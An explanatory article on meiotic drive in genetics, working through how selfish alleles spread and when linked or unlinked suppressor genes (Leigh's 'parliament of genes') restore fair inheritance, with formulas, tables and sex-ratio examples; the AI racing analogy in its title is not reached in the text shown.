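# Suppression of Meiotic Drive and the Parliament of Genes: When a Majority Restrains Selfish Genes, and What That Suggests About Restraining AI Racing

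## What is meiotic drive, and what is the parliament of genes?

Meiotic drive is biased inheritance. In animals, plants and fungi that reproduce sexually, a parent has two copies of most genes when it makes eggs, sperm or spores, and passes one copy to each offspring. Either copy usually has an even chance of being passed on, but a few genes reach more than half of the offspring of a parent with one copy, and sometimes nearly all of them. That advantage can make such a gene common even if it leaves its carriers less fertile or less likely to survive. The parliament of genes is the American biologist Egbert Leigh's name for an explanation of why these genes do not take over. Most of the other genes in an organism share in the harm and gain nothing from the bias, so natural selection tends to favour mutations among them that stop it.

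### Fair inheritance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that influences some feature of an organism, such as the colour of a petal or the working of an enzyme. Its position in the genome is its locus, and the alternative versions found there are alleles. DNA comes in long molecules called chromosomes, and most animals and plants have two sets, one from each parent. They therefore have two alleles at each locus, which may be the same or different. Natural selection acts on such differences through fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring an organism leaves relative to others in its population, so an organism with a fitness of 0.9 leaves nine for every ten left by one with a fitness of 1.

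Eggs, sperm and spores carry a single set of chromosomes because meiosis, the cell division that produces them, halves the number. The two members of each chromosome pair line up, swap matching segments (crossing over) and separate, over two rounds of division, into four cells. Which member of the pair ends up in which cell is random, so each allele has a 50 per cent probability of reaching any given egg or sperm. Gregor Mendel inferred this from crosses between pea plants in the nineteenth century, and geneticists call it his first law.

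Whether two genes are inherited together depends on where they lie. Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, so knowing which allele of one a sperm received doesn't help predict which allele of the other it received. Genes close together on the same chromosome are linked, and are usually inherited together because a crossover rarely falls between them. The recombination fraction, r, measures how often meiosis separates two genes, from 0 for genes that are never separated to 1/2 for unlinked genes.

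*A century of bias in genetics and evolution* (Hurst, 2019) shows how much evolutionary theory depends on each allele having a 50 per cent chance of being passed on. Suppose that two alleles have no effect on fitness, and that parents with one of each pass on the first with probability 0.5 + k and the second with probability 0.5 − k. If k is even slightly above zero, the first allele will in time replace the second. A harmful allele can also spread this way, and the larger k is, the more harm it can do and still spread. Selection on an allele depends solely on what it does for the organism only when k is zero. Hurst knows of no other science in which such an important body of theory starts by assuming the one value of a parameter that makes it work.

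Fair meiosis therefore ties the success of each gene to the success of the whole organism. Okasha (2012), in *Social justice, genomic justice and the veil of ignorance*, credits Leigh as the first to emphasise this, and compares it with a thought experiment from political philosophy in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing which member they will be, which pushes them towards impartial rules. The even odds in meiosis have a similar effect, because an allele with no better chance than its partner of reaching the next generation can become more common only if the organisms carrying it do well.

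Biologists in this field often describe genes as selfish, as cheating, or as having interests. These words are shorthand, since genes have no aims. Saying that a gene has an interest in an outcome means only that the outcome would make copies of that gene more common.

### Two ways to cheat

A driver is an allele that gets into more than half of the working eggs, sperm or spores of a parent that carries one copy of it. The review *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) describes two main ways drivers do this.

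The first is to kill the reproductive cells that lack the driver. Half of a one-copy male's sperm lack it, and if those sperm die or fail, nearly all the remaining sperm carry it. The best-known case is Segregation Distorter, a group of genes in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. Males that carry the group father offspring that almost all inherit it, as Ågren, Haig and McCoy (2022) describe in *Meiosis solved the problem of gerrymandering*. Segregation Distorter depends on two tightly linked loci, and a crossover between them breaks the mechanism. Fission yeast has a family of killer genes called *wtf*, each of which encodes a poison and an antidote. The poison destroys the spores that did not inherit the antidote. Genes of this kind can reach up to 100 per cent of a one-copy parent's progeny, according to *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers* (2017), and because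 they destroy reproductive cells they can directly cause infertility.

A killer on a sex chromosome is easy to notice because it skews the sex ratio of the offspring. A fruit fly's sperm produce daughters if they carry an X chromosome and sons if they carry a Y, so a male whose X chromosome disables his Y-bearing sperm has few sons or none. The Russian geneticist Sergey Gershenson reported such an X chromosome in 1928. Hurst credits him with what seems to be the first recognition that a gene can spread through biased transmission alone, without any help from natural selection, when fathers pass it to all their offspring instead of half.

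The other route is through female meiosis and needs no killing. In animals and flowering plants, female meiosis typically yields four products, one of which becomes the egg while the rest die. A chromosome gains an advantage if its position during division tends to put it in the egg and its partner in a discarded cell. Some monkeyflowers have a chromosome whose centromere, the site where the cell's machinery attaches to pull chromosomes apart, goes to the egg more often than its rival does. An abnormal version of chromosome 10 in maize also drives through female meiosis.

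Biologists use the term meiotic drive for both routes, although many killers act after meiosis. They have found drivers in yeasts, insects, plants and mice, and at least one in humans, but *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis* (2025) cautions that nobody knows how common drive is, since a driver with no visible effect may escape notice. Many drivers do have an effect, usually a harmful one. Edvalson and Larracuente distinguish harm caused by the mechanism itself, such as the loss of sperm, from harm caused by damaging mutations that accumulate on the same piece of chromosome and spread with the driver.

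### How a harmful driver spreads

*Mendel's First Law* (Veller, 2022), a theoretical study of how genomes suppress drivers, includes a worked example of how a driver spreads. The driver has a drive strength, δ, of 0.05, so a parent with one copy passes it to (1 + δ)/2, or 52.5 per cent, of its offspring. Its fitness cost, s, is 0.1, so an organism with two copies loses a tenth of its fitness, and one with a single copy loses none.

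While the driver is rare, almost every copy of it is in an organism with only one copy. If it makes up 1 per cent of the alleles at its locus and mating is random, only one organism in ten thousand has two copies and is harmed. The other carriers pass the driver to 52.5 per cent of their offspring instead of the usual 50 per cent, so the number of driver copies grows by almost 5 per cent each generation and doubles in about fourteen generations.

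As the driver becomes common, its copies meet in the same organism more often. Write p for its share of the alleles at the locus. With random mating, a fraction p² of organisms have two copies and a fraction 2p(1 − p) have one. The two-copy organisms reproduce at the rate 1 − s and pass on nothing but the driver. The one-copy organisms reproduce fully and pass it on at the rate (1 + δ)/2. Dividing by the average fitness of the population, 1 − p²s, gives the driver's share in the next generation:

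p′ = [p²(1 − s) + p(1 − p)(1 + δ)] / (1 − p²s)

Subtracting p and simplifying, the change from one generation to the next is

p′ − p = p(1 − p)(δ − ps) / (1 − p²s)

Every factor here except (δ − ps) is positive, so the driver spreads when ps is less than δ, declines when ps is greater, and reaches equilibrium at p = δ/s. In the example, that is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Average fitness at that point is 1 − 0.5² × 0.1 = 0.975, a loss of 2.5 per cent.

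Counting alleles gives the same balance, for example in a population of 1,000 organisms where the driver has reached a frequency of one half and a fully fit organism passes on two alleles.

| Organisms | Number | Driver copies passed on | Ordinary copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the driver | 250 | 450 | 0 |
| One copy | 500 | 525 | 475 |
| No copy | 250 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 975 | 975 |

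With fair inheritance, the one-copy organisms would pass on 500 copies of each allele, the totals would be 950 and 1,000, and the driver would decline like any other harmful allele. The 25 extra copies it gains at its partner's expense in one-copy organisms just offset the harm it does in two-copy ones. The population therefore keeps both the driver and the loss of fitness, because selection removes driver copies only as fast as the bias replaces them.

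This resting point exists only if δ is smaller than s. If the same driver reached 60 per cent of offspring (δ = 0.2), it would replace the other allele completely. Every organism would then have two copies, and average fitness would be 0.9. Inheritance at the locus would look fair because no other allele would remain.

The example is simplified, but several real drivers mainly harm organisms with two copies. Veller lists Segregation Distorter, the monkeyflower centromere, the maize chromosome and the mouse *t*-haplotype.

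### Bell's worry

If a harmful allele can spread on such a slight bias, it is puzzling that Mendel's ratios are so regular. In his 1982 book *The Masterpiece of Nature*, the evolutionary biologist Graham Bell suggested that alleles that distort inheritance may nearly always prevail, so that "most genomes are saturated with such alleles". Inheritance would then look fair because the two chromosomes of each pair would carry drivers of about equal strength. A driver with a 52.5 per cent chance of being inherited when paired with an ordinary chromosome would have only a 50 per cent chance when paired with an equally strong driver.

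Models from the 1970s gave Bell's picture some theoretical support. They showed that selection can favour genes that increase the bias at a nearby locus, so genes that strengthen drive might accumulate on the same chromosome as the driver. The breeding records that geneticists cite for Mendel's law cannot rule his picture out by themselves, because balanced drivers would produce the same even ratios as no drivers.

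The records are also less exact than they look. An observer has to score about 1,600 offspring of one-copy parents to place a transmission ratio of 52.5 per cent two standard errors away from 50. Edvalson and Larracuente point out that the classic drivers have large effects and were discovered by accident, whereas weak drive is hard to detect in the laboratory but can still matter over evolutionary time. Large screens of sperm and pooled offspring might find it, but they are fairly recent.

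### Leigh's parliament

Leigh had proposed an answer eleven years before Bell's book, in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971), and returned to it in a 1977 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Scott and West (2019) summarize his reasoning in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*. A gene that promotes itself at the organism's expense lowers the fitness of most of the organism's other genes, so those genes all benefit if it is suppressed. They also far outnumber it, so suppression is likely to succeed.

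In the worked example, a gene on a different chromosome from the driver gains nothing from the driver's 52.5 per cent, because it goes to half of the offspring whichever allele they inherit at the driver's locus. But a quarter of the organisms have two copies of the driver, and the gene's copies in those organisms leave a tenth fewer descendants. The same is true of every gene on every chromosome except the driver's own. Leigh called the few genes that gain from a distortion the cabal and the rest the commonwealth. He used a model to show that selection could favour a suppressor of a gene that skews the sex ratio. In 1987 he wrote that the majority "will combine against any member which pursues its selfish advantage".

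"Combine" is the word most likely to mislead, because the genes in a genome do not vote or act together. A suppressor is an allele that reduces or abolishes a driver's advantage, and it begins as a mutation at one locus in one organism. In Veller's model, a single copy appears and then either vanishes, as most new mutations do, or spreads. Its fate depends on chance and on whether the organisms that inherit it leave more offspring than those that do not. The size of that difference varies with the suppressor's distance from the driver. The thousands of other genes harmed by the same driver do not help the suppressor spread. Their number matters because a suppressor mutation might occur at any of them, and one that spreads may be enough to restore fair inheritance for all. Scientia's *How Ecosystems are Built*, a profile of Leigh, describes the outcome as a "moral" rule that evolved without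 consciousness.

Leigh's idea won wide acceptance. The population geneticist James Crow, who wrote the 1991 paper *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact?*, thought this kind of suppression was the main reason inheritance stays fair. Hurst is less convinced, and finds it unclear what the parliamentary language means in practice. If a suppressor harms its carriers, driver and suppressor may both persist, and inheritance need not return to 50 per cent. The models also assume that nearly all genes, including the suppressors, already follow Mendel's rule, and Hurst knows of no work on what would happen in a species where bias was the norm.

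He also doubts that fairness needs a special explanation, since meiosis gives even odds unless something interferes. Where something has interfered, the driver may have replaced its rival long ago and become undetectable, as the 60 per cent driver above would. Fungi offer some support for this, since biologists tend to find drivers in the more inbred species. Inbreeding slows a driver's spread, which gives observers more time to detect it before it replaces its rival. By the same reasoning, Segregation Distorter and the mouse *t*-haplotype are famous partly because two copies tend to be lethal or cause sterility, which keeps these drivers from ever replacing the ordinary chromosome.

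Hurst is surely right that a locus where no driver has ever arisen needs no suppressor. His second argument covers drivers that are strong relative to the harm they do, but not the driver in the worked example, which stops spreading at a frequency of one half and leaves the ordinary allele in place. Such a driver would go on biasing inheritance in half of the population every generation until some mutation interfered with it. How strongly selection would favour that mutation, if at all, depends on where in the genome it arose.

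## Which genes gain by suppressing a driver, and by how much?

Suppressor mutations can arise almost anywhere in a genome. Which one usually stops a driver depends on how much a suppressor gains at each locus and how many such loci there are. The few genes right beside the driver gain most from suppressing it, while the thousands on other chromosomes each gain far less.

### Eshel's result

Úbeda and Haig (2005), in *On the Evolutionary Stability of Mendelian Segregation*, explain the mechanism behind the models that seemed to support Bell's picture. Suppose that a mutation close to the locus of allele A strengthens the bias in A's favour. Copies of the mutation that sit beside A enter more offspring than copies beside A's rival, so in time most copies sit beside A and share its advantage. A mutation that weakens the bias can spread in the same way beside the rival, so selection could push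 inheritance away from 50 per cent as easily as towards it. But Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, found that when a driver kills organisms with two copies, its suppressors always become more common, whereas genes that strengthen it do so only if they are tightly enough linked to it.

In 1985 the mathematical biologist Ilan Eshel showed that a rare mutation unlinked to the driver always becomes more common if it brings inheritance closer to 50 per cent, and always becomes rarer if it takes inheritance further away. An unlinked mutation gets no share of A's extra transmission, so only the fitness of the offspring that inherit it can change its frequency. In Eshel's model that fitness is highest when inheritance is fair.

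Most of a genome is unlinked to any particular locus, at least in species with many chromosomes, so most mutations that could alter the bias at a locus will spread only if they reduce it. Crow based his explanation in *Why is Mendelian segregation so exact?* on this mathematics, and argued that it gives genomes a standing mechanism for removing genes that bias segregation in their own favor.

### How a suppressor ends up in fitter offspring

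It is not obvious how an unlinked suppressor gains anything. *Evading resistance to gene drives* (Gomulkiewicz, Thies and Bull, 2021) works through the process step by step, looking at artificial drivers that biologists hope to release against disease-carrying insects and crop pests, and at the mutations that might defeat them.

A suppressor that fully restores fair inheritance does not improve its own inheritance, because a parent with one copy passes it to half of the offspring whether or not a driver is present. In the simplest models it has no effect on its carrier's health either. Its only effect is that parents with one copy each of the driver and the ordinary allele pass on the two equally, instead of passing on the driver more often. Offspring that inherit the suppressor therefore have the ordinary allele more often than the average offspring does. Because the ordinary allele is fitter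 than the driver, organisms with the suppressor leave slightly more descendants than the rest of the population, and the suppressor becomes more common along with the ordinary allele.

Linkage disequilibrium is a non-random association between alleles at two loci, which need not be linked. An allele hitchhikes when it spreads through its association with a fitter one. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues conclude that a suppressor at a different locus from the driver can spread only by hitchhiking, at least when one copy suppresses the driver completely.

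The effect is small when counted in offspring. Suppose one-copy parents from the running example each carry one copy of an unlinked suppressor and leave 1,000 offspring between them. Without suppression, 525 of the offspring would inherit the driver, and with suppression 500 do. The suppressor also goes to 500 offspring. About 250 of those inherit the driver too, compared with about 262 without suppression. The suppressor therefore avoids the driver in roughly one extra offspring out of every forty that inherit the suppressor.

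The other 500 offspring, which did not inherit the suppressor, benefit just as much. The suppressor still gains, because while it is rare, nearly all copies of the alternative allele at its locus are in families where nothing restrains the driver, and those copies do no better than the population average.

### The gain to an unlinked gene

Veller's formula for this multiplies three quantities. As before, p is the driver's share of the alleles at its locus, which is 0.5 in the example.

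The suppressor makes a difference only in organisms with one copy of the driver. If the driver's frequency is p, they make up 2p(1 − p) of the population, which is half when p = 1/2.

In such a parent, the suppressor lowers the chance that an offspring inherits the driver from (1 + δ)/2 to 1/2, a reduction of δ/2, or 0.025.

An offspring that inherits the driver from this parent loses fitness only if its other parent also passes on the driver. That happens with probability p, and the loss is then s. The average fitness loss from inheriting the driver is therefore ps, or 0.05.

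The product is the average gain in fitness, over one generation, for offspring that inherit the suppressor:

2p(1 − p) × δ/2 × ps = p²(1 − p)δs = 0.000625

This leaves out the effect of earlier generations. A suppressor's grandparents and great-grandparents may also have carried it, and some of the association that it built up in them with the ordinary allele survives. When the two loci are unlinked, meiosis breaks up half of the existing association in each generation. The total is then this generation's contribution, plus half of the previous one's, plus a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2, so the suppressor's full advantage is about

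2p²(1 − p)δs = 0.00125

In the example, a rare unlinked suppressor therefore becomes about 0.125 per cent more common each generation. At that rate, its frequency takes about 550 generations to double, whereas the driver's took about 14 when it was rare.

Most new mutations disappear by chance before selection can have much effect, because a single copy may fail to reach the next generation. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation with a small advantage escapes this early loss with a probability of about twice the advantage. For the unlinked suppressor, that is 0.0025, or one in 400.

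### The gain to a gene beside the driver

A suppressor that arises at the driver's locus, or so near it that recombination almost never separates the two, stays with the allele it arose beside.

If a suppressor arises closely linked to the driver, it disables the allele it is inherited with. The pair still harms its carriers but no longer has an advantage in inheritance, so selection removes it like any other harmful allele. A new suppressor arises beside the driver with probability p, the driver's frequency.

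With probability 1 − p the mutation arises beside the ordinary allele. No organism that inherits this pair can have two copies of the driver, because one of its two chromosomes has the ordinary allele there. Its fitness is therefore 1, while the population average is 1 − p²s, or 0.975. The suppressor's advantage is p²s/(1 − p²s), which is close to

p²s = 0.025

That is twenty times the unlinked advantage, and it equals the transmission the ordinary allele was losing to drive. A copy of the ordinary allele is paired with the driver with probability p, and when paired it loses a fraction δ of its normal transmission, so its average loss is pδ, which is again 0.025. At equilibrium this loss exactly offsets the ordinary allele's higher fitness. The suppressor removes the loss and leaves the fitness advantage.

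Under Haldane's rule, a suppressor beside the ordinary allele has a 0.05 chance of establishing itself, while one beside the driver has virtually no chance. Since p is one half, the average chance is 0.025, or one in 40.

Between the extremes, meiosis breaks up a fraction r of the suppressor's association with the ordinary allele each generation, so the association builds up to 1/r times one generation's contribution. The suppressor's chance of becoming established is then about 2p²(1 − p)δs/r, as long as it is not very close to the driver.

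| Recombination fraction between suppressor and driver | Average chance that a new suppressor establishes itself |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (unlinked) | 0.0025 |
| 1/4 | 0.005 |
| 1/10 | 0.0125 |
| 0 (same locus) | 0.025 |

Veller tested these approximations by simulating populations of 10,000 randomly mating organisms. Each run began with the driver at its equilibrium frequency and a single copy of a suppressor at a chosen distance from the driver. It ended when either gene had vanished or the suppressor had passed 99 per cent. He started the mutation in each possible genetic background, weighted the results by how common each background was, and repeated the runs often enough to make the sampling error negligible. The simulated chances agreed well with the formulas for suppressors at the driver's locus and for unlinked suppressors, and they fell steadily as the recombination fraction rose.

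### Party or parliament?

Veller calls the linked genes the party and keeps Leigh's parliament for the unlinked ones. To compare them, he divides the unlinked chance of establishing by the chance at the driver's own locus:

4p²(1 − p)δs / 2p²(1 − p)s = 2δ

In the example the ratio is 0.1, so a suppressor mutation at a given unlinked locus is a tenth as likely to become established as one beside the driver. Unlinked loci can make up the difference only by being more numerous.

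Suppose that a genome has n chromosomes of equal size, that suppressor mutations are equally likely at every locus, and that there is no crossing over, so that every gene on the driver's chromosome is completely linked to it. The other n − 1 chromosomes each supply suppressors at 2δ times the rate of the driver's chromosome. Unlinked suppression is the more likely outcome when 2δ(n − 1) is greater than 1, which means when

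n > 1 + 1/(2δ)

For δ = 0.05 the threshold is 11. With exactly eleven chromosomes, the ten unlinked ones together match the driver's own.

| Drive strength (δ) | Share of offspring inheriting the driver from a one-copy parent | Chromosomes above which unlinked suppression is likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 11 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 2 |

Crossing over lowers these thresholds because it loosens the link between the driver and much of its own chromosome. If a chromosome undergoes one crossover on average each time a parent passes it on, and the driver is in the middle, then combining Veller's two approximations for the running example gives a suppressor at a random place on that chromosome a chance of about 0.0095. That is a little under four times the chance of an unlinked suppressor, so around five such chromosomes would be enough. Two equal chromosomes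 would never be enough, because the party and the parliament would have the same number of loci and the party's loci would have the better chance.

Stronger drive favours suppression by the parliament of unlinked genes over suppression by linked genes, and the driver's harm to organisms doesn't affect this comparison. Veller points out that people in the field would probably have guessed the opposite. Unlinked genes suffer from a driver only through the harm it does to organisms, so one might expect their share of the suppression to rise with that harm. Linked genes can also lose transmission to the driver, so one might expect strong drive to favour suppression by them.

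This is because the two kinds of suppressor become associated with the ordinary allele in different ways. A successful linked suppressor has the association from the start because of where it happened to arise. An unlinked suppressor has to build the association by removing bias in each generation, and it can build more when there is more bias to remove. In both cases the benefit of a given amount of association is proportional to s, so s cancels when one suppressor's benefit is divided by the other's, and δ remains.

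Doubling the fitness loss in the example to s = 0.2 shows the cancellation. The driver then settles at a frequency of 0.25 instead of 0.5. A suppressor's chance of establishing is about 0.0019 if it is unlinked and 0.019 if it is beside the driver, so the ratio is still 0.1. Both chances are lower because a more harmful driver is rarer, so fewer organisms have two copies of it.

A suppressor at an unlinked locus would have the better chance only if δ were above one half. Few drivers can exceed one half, because most act in only one sex. A driver passed to every offspring of fathers with one copy, and to half the offspring of mothers with one copy, would have an average δ of exactly one half.

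The ratio does not seem to depend on the driver harming only organisms with two copies. Veller repeated the calculation for a driver that persists because organisms with one copy are fitter than those with two copies or none, and got 2δ again.

### What a costly suppressor changes

So far we have assumed that the suppressor doesn't reduce its carriers' fitness. Real suppressors sometimes do, and even a small reduction can shift the balance from the parliament to the party.

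If a suppressor lowers its carriers' fitness by c, its advantage falls by about c, whatever its locus. In the running example, the advantage before this reduction is 0.00125 for an unlinked suppressor and 0.025 for a linked one. A suppressor that lowers fitness by more than 2.5 per cent therefore cannot spread from any locus, and one that lowers it by between 0.125 and 2.5 per cent can spread only if it is linked to the driver. If c is 1 per cent, for example, a suppressor beside the ordinary allele still has an advantage of 0.015, but an unlinked suppressor is at a disadvantage, even if thousands of unlinked genes could suppress the driver.

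At a cost below 0.125 per cent, both linked and unlinked suppressors can spread, but the cost takes a much larger share of the unlinked suppressor's smaller advantage. A cost of 0.1 per cent leaves the unlinked suppressor with a fifth of its advantage and cuts its chance of establishing from 0.0025 to 0.0005. The average chance for a suppressor beside the driver falls only from 0.025 to 0.024, so it goes from ten times the unlinked suppressor's chance to 48 times. Without crossing over, a genome would then need more than 49 chromosomes, rather than more than eleven, for unlinked suppression to be the likelier outcome.

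This is the most serious qualification to Leigh's argument from Veller's model. Scott and West's model also has a cost above which suppression fails.

Many natural suppressors remove only part of a driver's bias. According to Veller, partial suppression reduces the chances of linked and unlinked suppressors by about the same fraction, so it slows suppression without changing where suppression is likely to come from.

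### How far the model reaches

The driver's position on its chromosome affects how soon a suppressor appears. A driver in the middle has close neighbours on both sides, and no gene is further away than half the chromosome's length, whereas a driver at the tip has close neighbours on only one side. For the chromosome with one crossover on average, the chance for a randomly placed linked suppressor is about 0.0095 if the driver is in the middle and about 0.006 if it is at the tip. Veller therefore predicts that centromeres, which biologists have long suspected of driving, should be suppressed faster in species where they lie near the middle of their chromosomes than in species where they lie near the ends.

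Several of the model's assumptions bias the comparison, in different directions. Real chromosomes differ in size, which raises the share of gene pairs that are linked and so helps the party. Suppressor mutations are also unlikely to be equally common everywhere. Cells often silence drivers through RNA interference, in which short RNA molecules shut down genes whose sequence matches their own. The most likely source of a match is the same region of the partner chromosome, so this mechanism favours linked suppressors. Centromere drivers probably favour unlinked ones, because their likely suppressors are changes in the proteins that attach to centromeres, and the genes for those proteins will usually be on another chromosome.

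The model also assumes that organisms with one copy of the driver have full fitness. But drivers that kill sperm often leave males with one copy with fewer working sperm, and Úbeda and Haig suggest that unlinked genes may benefit from fair inheritance partly because it keeps male fertility high. A suppressor that rescued those sperm would gain directly as well as through hitchhiking, so the formula would underestimate the unlinked advantage.

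The most important assumption is probably that the driver is at a stable equilibrium. Selection for the suppressor then lasts indefinitely, and many suppressor mutations can appear and fail before one succeeds. There is much less time if the driver is replacing the ordinary allele. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues simulated a driver that one-copy males passed to all their offspring and that reduced the fitness of two-copy organisms by 20 per cent. An unlinked suppressor that did not itself reduce fitness started at 1.5 per cent of the alleles at its locus. It became modestly more common while the driver spread, but the driver still replaced the ordinary allele. After that, the suppressor had nothing to hitchhike with and stopped becoming more common.

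In the same simulations, an unlinked suppressor that did not itself reduce fitness could stop the driver only when organisms with two copies of the driver lost more than about 30 per cent of their fitness. Suppressors did better when they were common at the start, or when they were linked to the driver with a recombination fraction of 1/4. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues welcome the failure of suppression because they want to design artificial drivers that wild populations cannot resist. For the parliament of genes, it means a moderately harmful driver can spread too fast for suppressors to stop it.

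### When unlinked genes favour unfair inheritance

Eshel's theorem depends on a driver having the same effect in eggs as in sperm. Úbeda and Haig reviewed the known cases of drive on non-sex chromosomes and found none where this was true. When they rebuilt the model to allow different effects in the two sexes, fair inheritance was no longer stable.

The exception arises at loci where organisms with two different alleles are fitter than organisms with two of the same. In the extreme case, having two of the same allele is fatal, so if both alleles are equally common and inheritance is fair, half of all offspring die. If instead one allele went into every sperm and the other into every egg, every offspring would have one of each and none would die. A mutation that shifts inheritance toward this pattern can spread even if it is unlinked to the locus, because, like a suppressor, it ends up in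 fitter offspring. Úbeda and Haig call the endpoint all-and-none segregation, and found that no unlinked mutation could dislodge it. At least 57 species of flowering plants inherit their chromosomes this way, including some evening primroses.

Unlinked genes favour whatever pattern of inheritance gives the fittest offspring, which is usually but not always 50 per cent. Úbeda and Haig offer several reasons why exceptions are rare. Usually an allele has the same effect whichever parent it came from, and then selection favours a mutation only if it shifts inheritance in opposite directions in eggs and sperm at the same time. Selection for such a mutation is also very weak at first, because the benefit appears only when one of the few altered eggs meets one of the few altered sperm.

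### Drivers that skew the sex ratio

A driver on a sex chromosome can favour the spread of suppressors even if every carrier is healthy, because it changes the ratio of sons to daughters. Leigh modelled this kind of driver in 1971. The argument builds on an older explanation of why most species produce about equal numbers of males and females. Biologists credit that explanation to Ronald Fisher, who published it in 1930, although *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* traces a version to Carl Düsing in 1884.

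Hamilton (1967) sets out Fisher's reasoning about the sex ratio. If male births are rarer than female births, the average male has more children than the average female, because every child has one father and one mother. Parents with a genetic tendency to produce sons will then have more grandchildren than other parents, and the genes behind that tendency will spread. As males become more common, the advantage shrinks, and it disappears when the sexes are equal in number. The same reasoning applies when female births are rarer.

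Hamilton saw that this applies only to genes that pass through both sons and daughters, as genes on the autosomes (all chromosomes except the sex chromosomes) do. A Y chromosome goes only to sons, so daughters do not help it spread, and a Y that disabled all the X-bearing sperm would have a constant advantage however scarce females became. He calculated how such a mutation would spread in a population where each female had two offspring and one male in 1,000 began with the driving Y. By the fifteenth generation the expected number of females was below one. A driving X spreads about a third as fast. Hamilton argued that a mutation on an autosome or on the X that suppressed the driving Y would spread by Fisher's principle, slowing the Y without ever quite stopping it and hiding the Y's effect on the sex ratio.

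When a driving X has made males scarce, an autosomal suppressor gives males who carry that X more grandchildren. Suppose a population has 400 males and 600 females, and each female has two children. The 1,200 children average three per male. If a male with the driving X has ten children, all are daughters, and he has 20 grandchildren. If he also has a suppressor that restores fair inheritance, he has five sons and five daughters, who give him 15 + 10 = 25 grandchildren. The average parent of ten in this population has four sons and six daughters, and 24 grandchildren.

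Milchtaich (1992), in *A General Approach to Genetic Equilibria with an Uneven Sex Ratio*, gives the general rule. If males make up a fraction M of the population and females a fraction F, a parent whose offspring are a fraction m sons and f daughters has

½(m/M + f/F)

times the typical number of grandchildren. For the male with the suppressor this is ½(0.5/0.4 + 0.5/0.6), or about 1.04, and for the male without it ½(1/0.6), or about 0.83.

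The suppressor helps only in males that carry the driving X. If drive is complete and the population is 40 per cent male, about a fifth of fathers carry it. Half of the suppressor's copies are in males, so about one copy in ten can gain, and the average advantage is about 0.02 per generation. This is about seventeen times the unlinked advantage in the running example, but the driver here is also far stronger.

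Suppose a weaker driving X, with δ = 0.05, has replaced every other X and does no harm apart from skewing the sex ratio. Then 47.5 per cent of offspring are sons, and by Milchtaich's formula a father with a suppressor has 1.0025 times the typical number of grandchildren. Averaged over both sexes, the suppressor's advantage is 0.00125, the same as that of the unlinked suppressor in the running example. Selection for suppressors of an ordinary driver ends once the driver has replaced its rival, but selection for suppressors of a driving X continues for as long as the sex ratio stays skewed.

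A Y chromosome in a male with a complete driving X reaches no offspring, so a Y that resists the driver gains far more than any autosomal suppressor. A suppressor on the driving X would only reduce its own transmission. Veller notes that in species where the Y is missing or has lost most of its genes, suppression of a driving X therefore has to come from unlinked genes.

Studies of fruit flies support some of this. Decarvalho (1993), in *Autosomal suppressors of sex-ratio in Drosophila mediopunctata*, found at least four autosomal suppressors of a driving X in one species, one on each major autosome. But in the mathematical model in *Evolution of autosomal suppression of the sex-ratio trait in Drosophila* (2004), autosomal suppressors cannot invade when the driving X is very harmful to the males that carry it. The review *Genetic conflict and the origin of multigene families* lists some sex-ratio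 systems in which biologists have found no autosomal suppression, and others with no known suppression of any kind.

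## When does the majority win?

An unlinked suppressor gains little by restoring fair inheritance, because it benefits only by ending up in slightly fitter offspring. Scott and West modelled selfish genes that instead gain by changing a trait of the organism. Silencing such a gene immediately makes the suppressor's own carrier fitter, so the suppressor can spread from almost any locus even if suppression itself does a fair amount of harm. In these models the majority usually wins. It loses when the distortion does less harm than suppression would, and it does badly when the selfish minority makes up a large share of the genome or when suppressor mutations are rare.

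The models address a puzzle about adaptation. Behavioural ecologists assume that organisms act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, and this assumption has worked well for predicting foraging, parental care and the ratio of sons to daughters. Yet selfish genes are widespread, and many of them distort the sex ratio. Patten, Schenkel and Ågren (2023) call this the paradox of the organism in *Adaptation in the face of internal conflict*, and Ågren and Patten (2025) edited a book of essays on it, *The paradox of the organism*. Scott and West first modelled the sex ratio alone, then genes that change how much organisms help others and genes that make bacteria release useful substances. They built the general model only after all three cases gave similar results.

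### Genes that gain by changing the organism

A trait distorter is a gene that gains by shifting a trait away from the value that would maximise the organism's fitness. One example is a driving X chromosome, which gains when its male carriers have daughters instead of sons. Another is a gene that is active only when it comes from the mother. Half-siblings with the same mother can both inherit such a gene from her, but they have no father in common, so the gene can spread by making its carrier help siblings more than is good for the carrier. Scott and West's third example is a gene on a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria can pass to their neighbours. If the gene makes its host release a substance that helps nearby bacteria, many of those bacteria may carry the plasmid too.

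Segregation Distorter does not fit this definition because it gains by ruining rival sperm in males with one copy, which requires no change in any other trait of the fly. Any harm to the fly is a by-product, so a version that killed as many rival sperm but harmed the fly less would replace the original. Selection on the driver and selection on the rest of the genome therefore both tend to reduce the harm. With a trait distorter, only the rest of the genome gains from reducing the distortion, because the distortion is the source of the distorter's advantage. A distorter also keeps changing the trait after it has replaced every rival allele, whereas a pure driver then has no rivals left to drive against.

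For these reasons Scott and West leave pure drivers out of their argument, which narrows what it can prove. Selection on a driver reduces only the harm that the driver can shed. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, point out that many long-lasting drivers have acquired chromosome inversions, which prevent recombination and so keep the parts of the driver together. Selection removes harmful mutations less effectively from these regions, so the mutations accumulate. An organism whose traits are free of distortion can therefore still carry harmful drivers.

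### When the distorter spreads and when the suppressor does

Scott and West's general model leaves the trait unspecified. The distorter shifts the trait by an amount k, and a larger shift brings the distorter a larger gain but does more harm to the organism. For simplicity, the model treats the gain as biased inheritance. A parent with one copy passes the distorter to (1 + t)/2 of its offspring, where t corresponds to the drive strength δ of the running example. The harm, h, is the fraction of fitness an organism loses to the distortion, and one copy is enough to cause the full loss.

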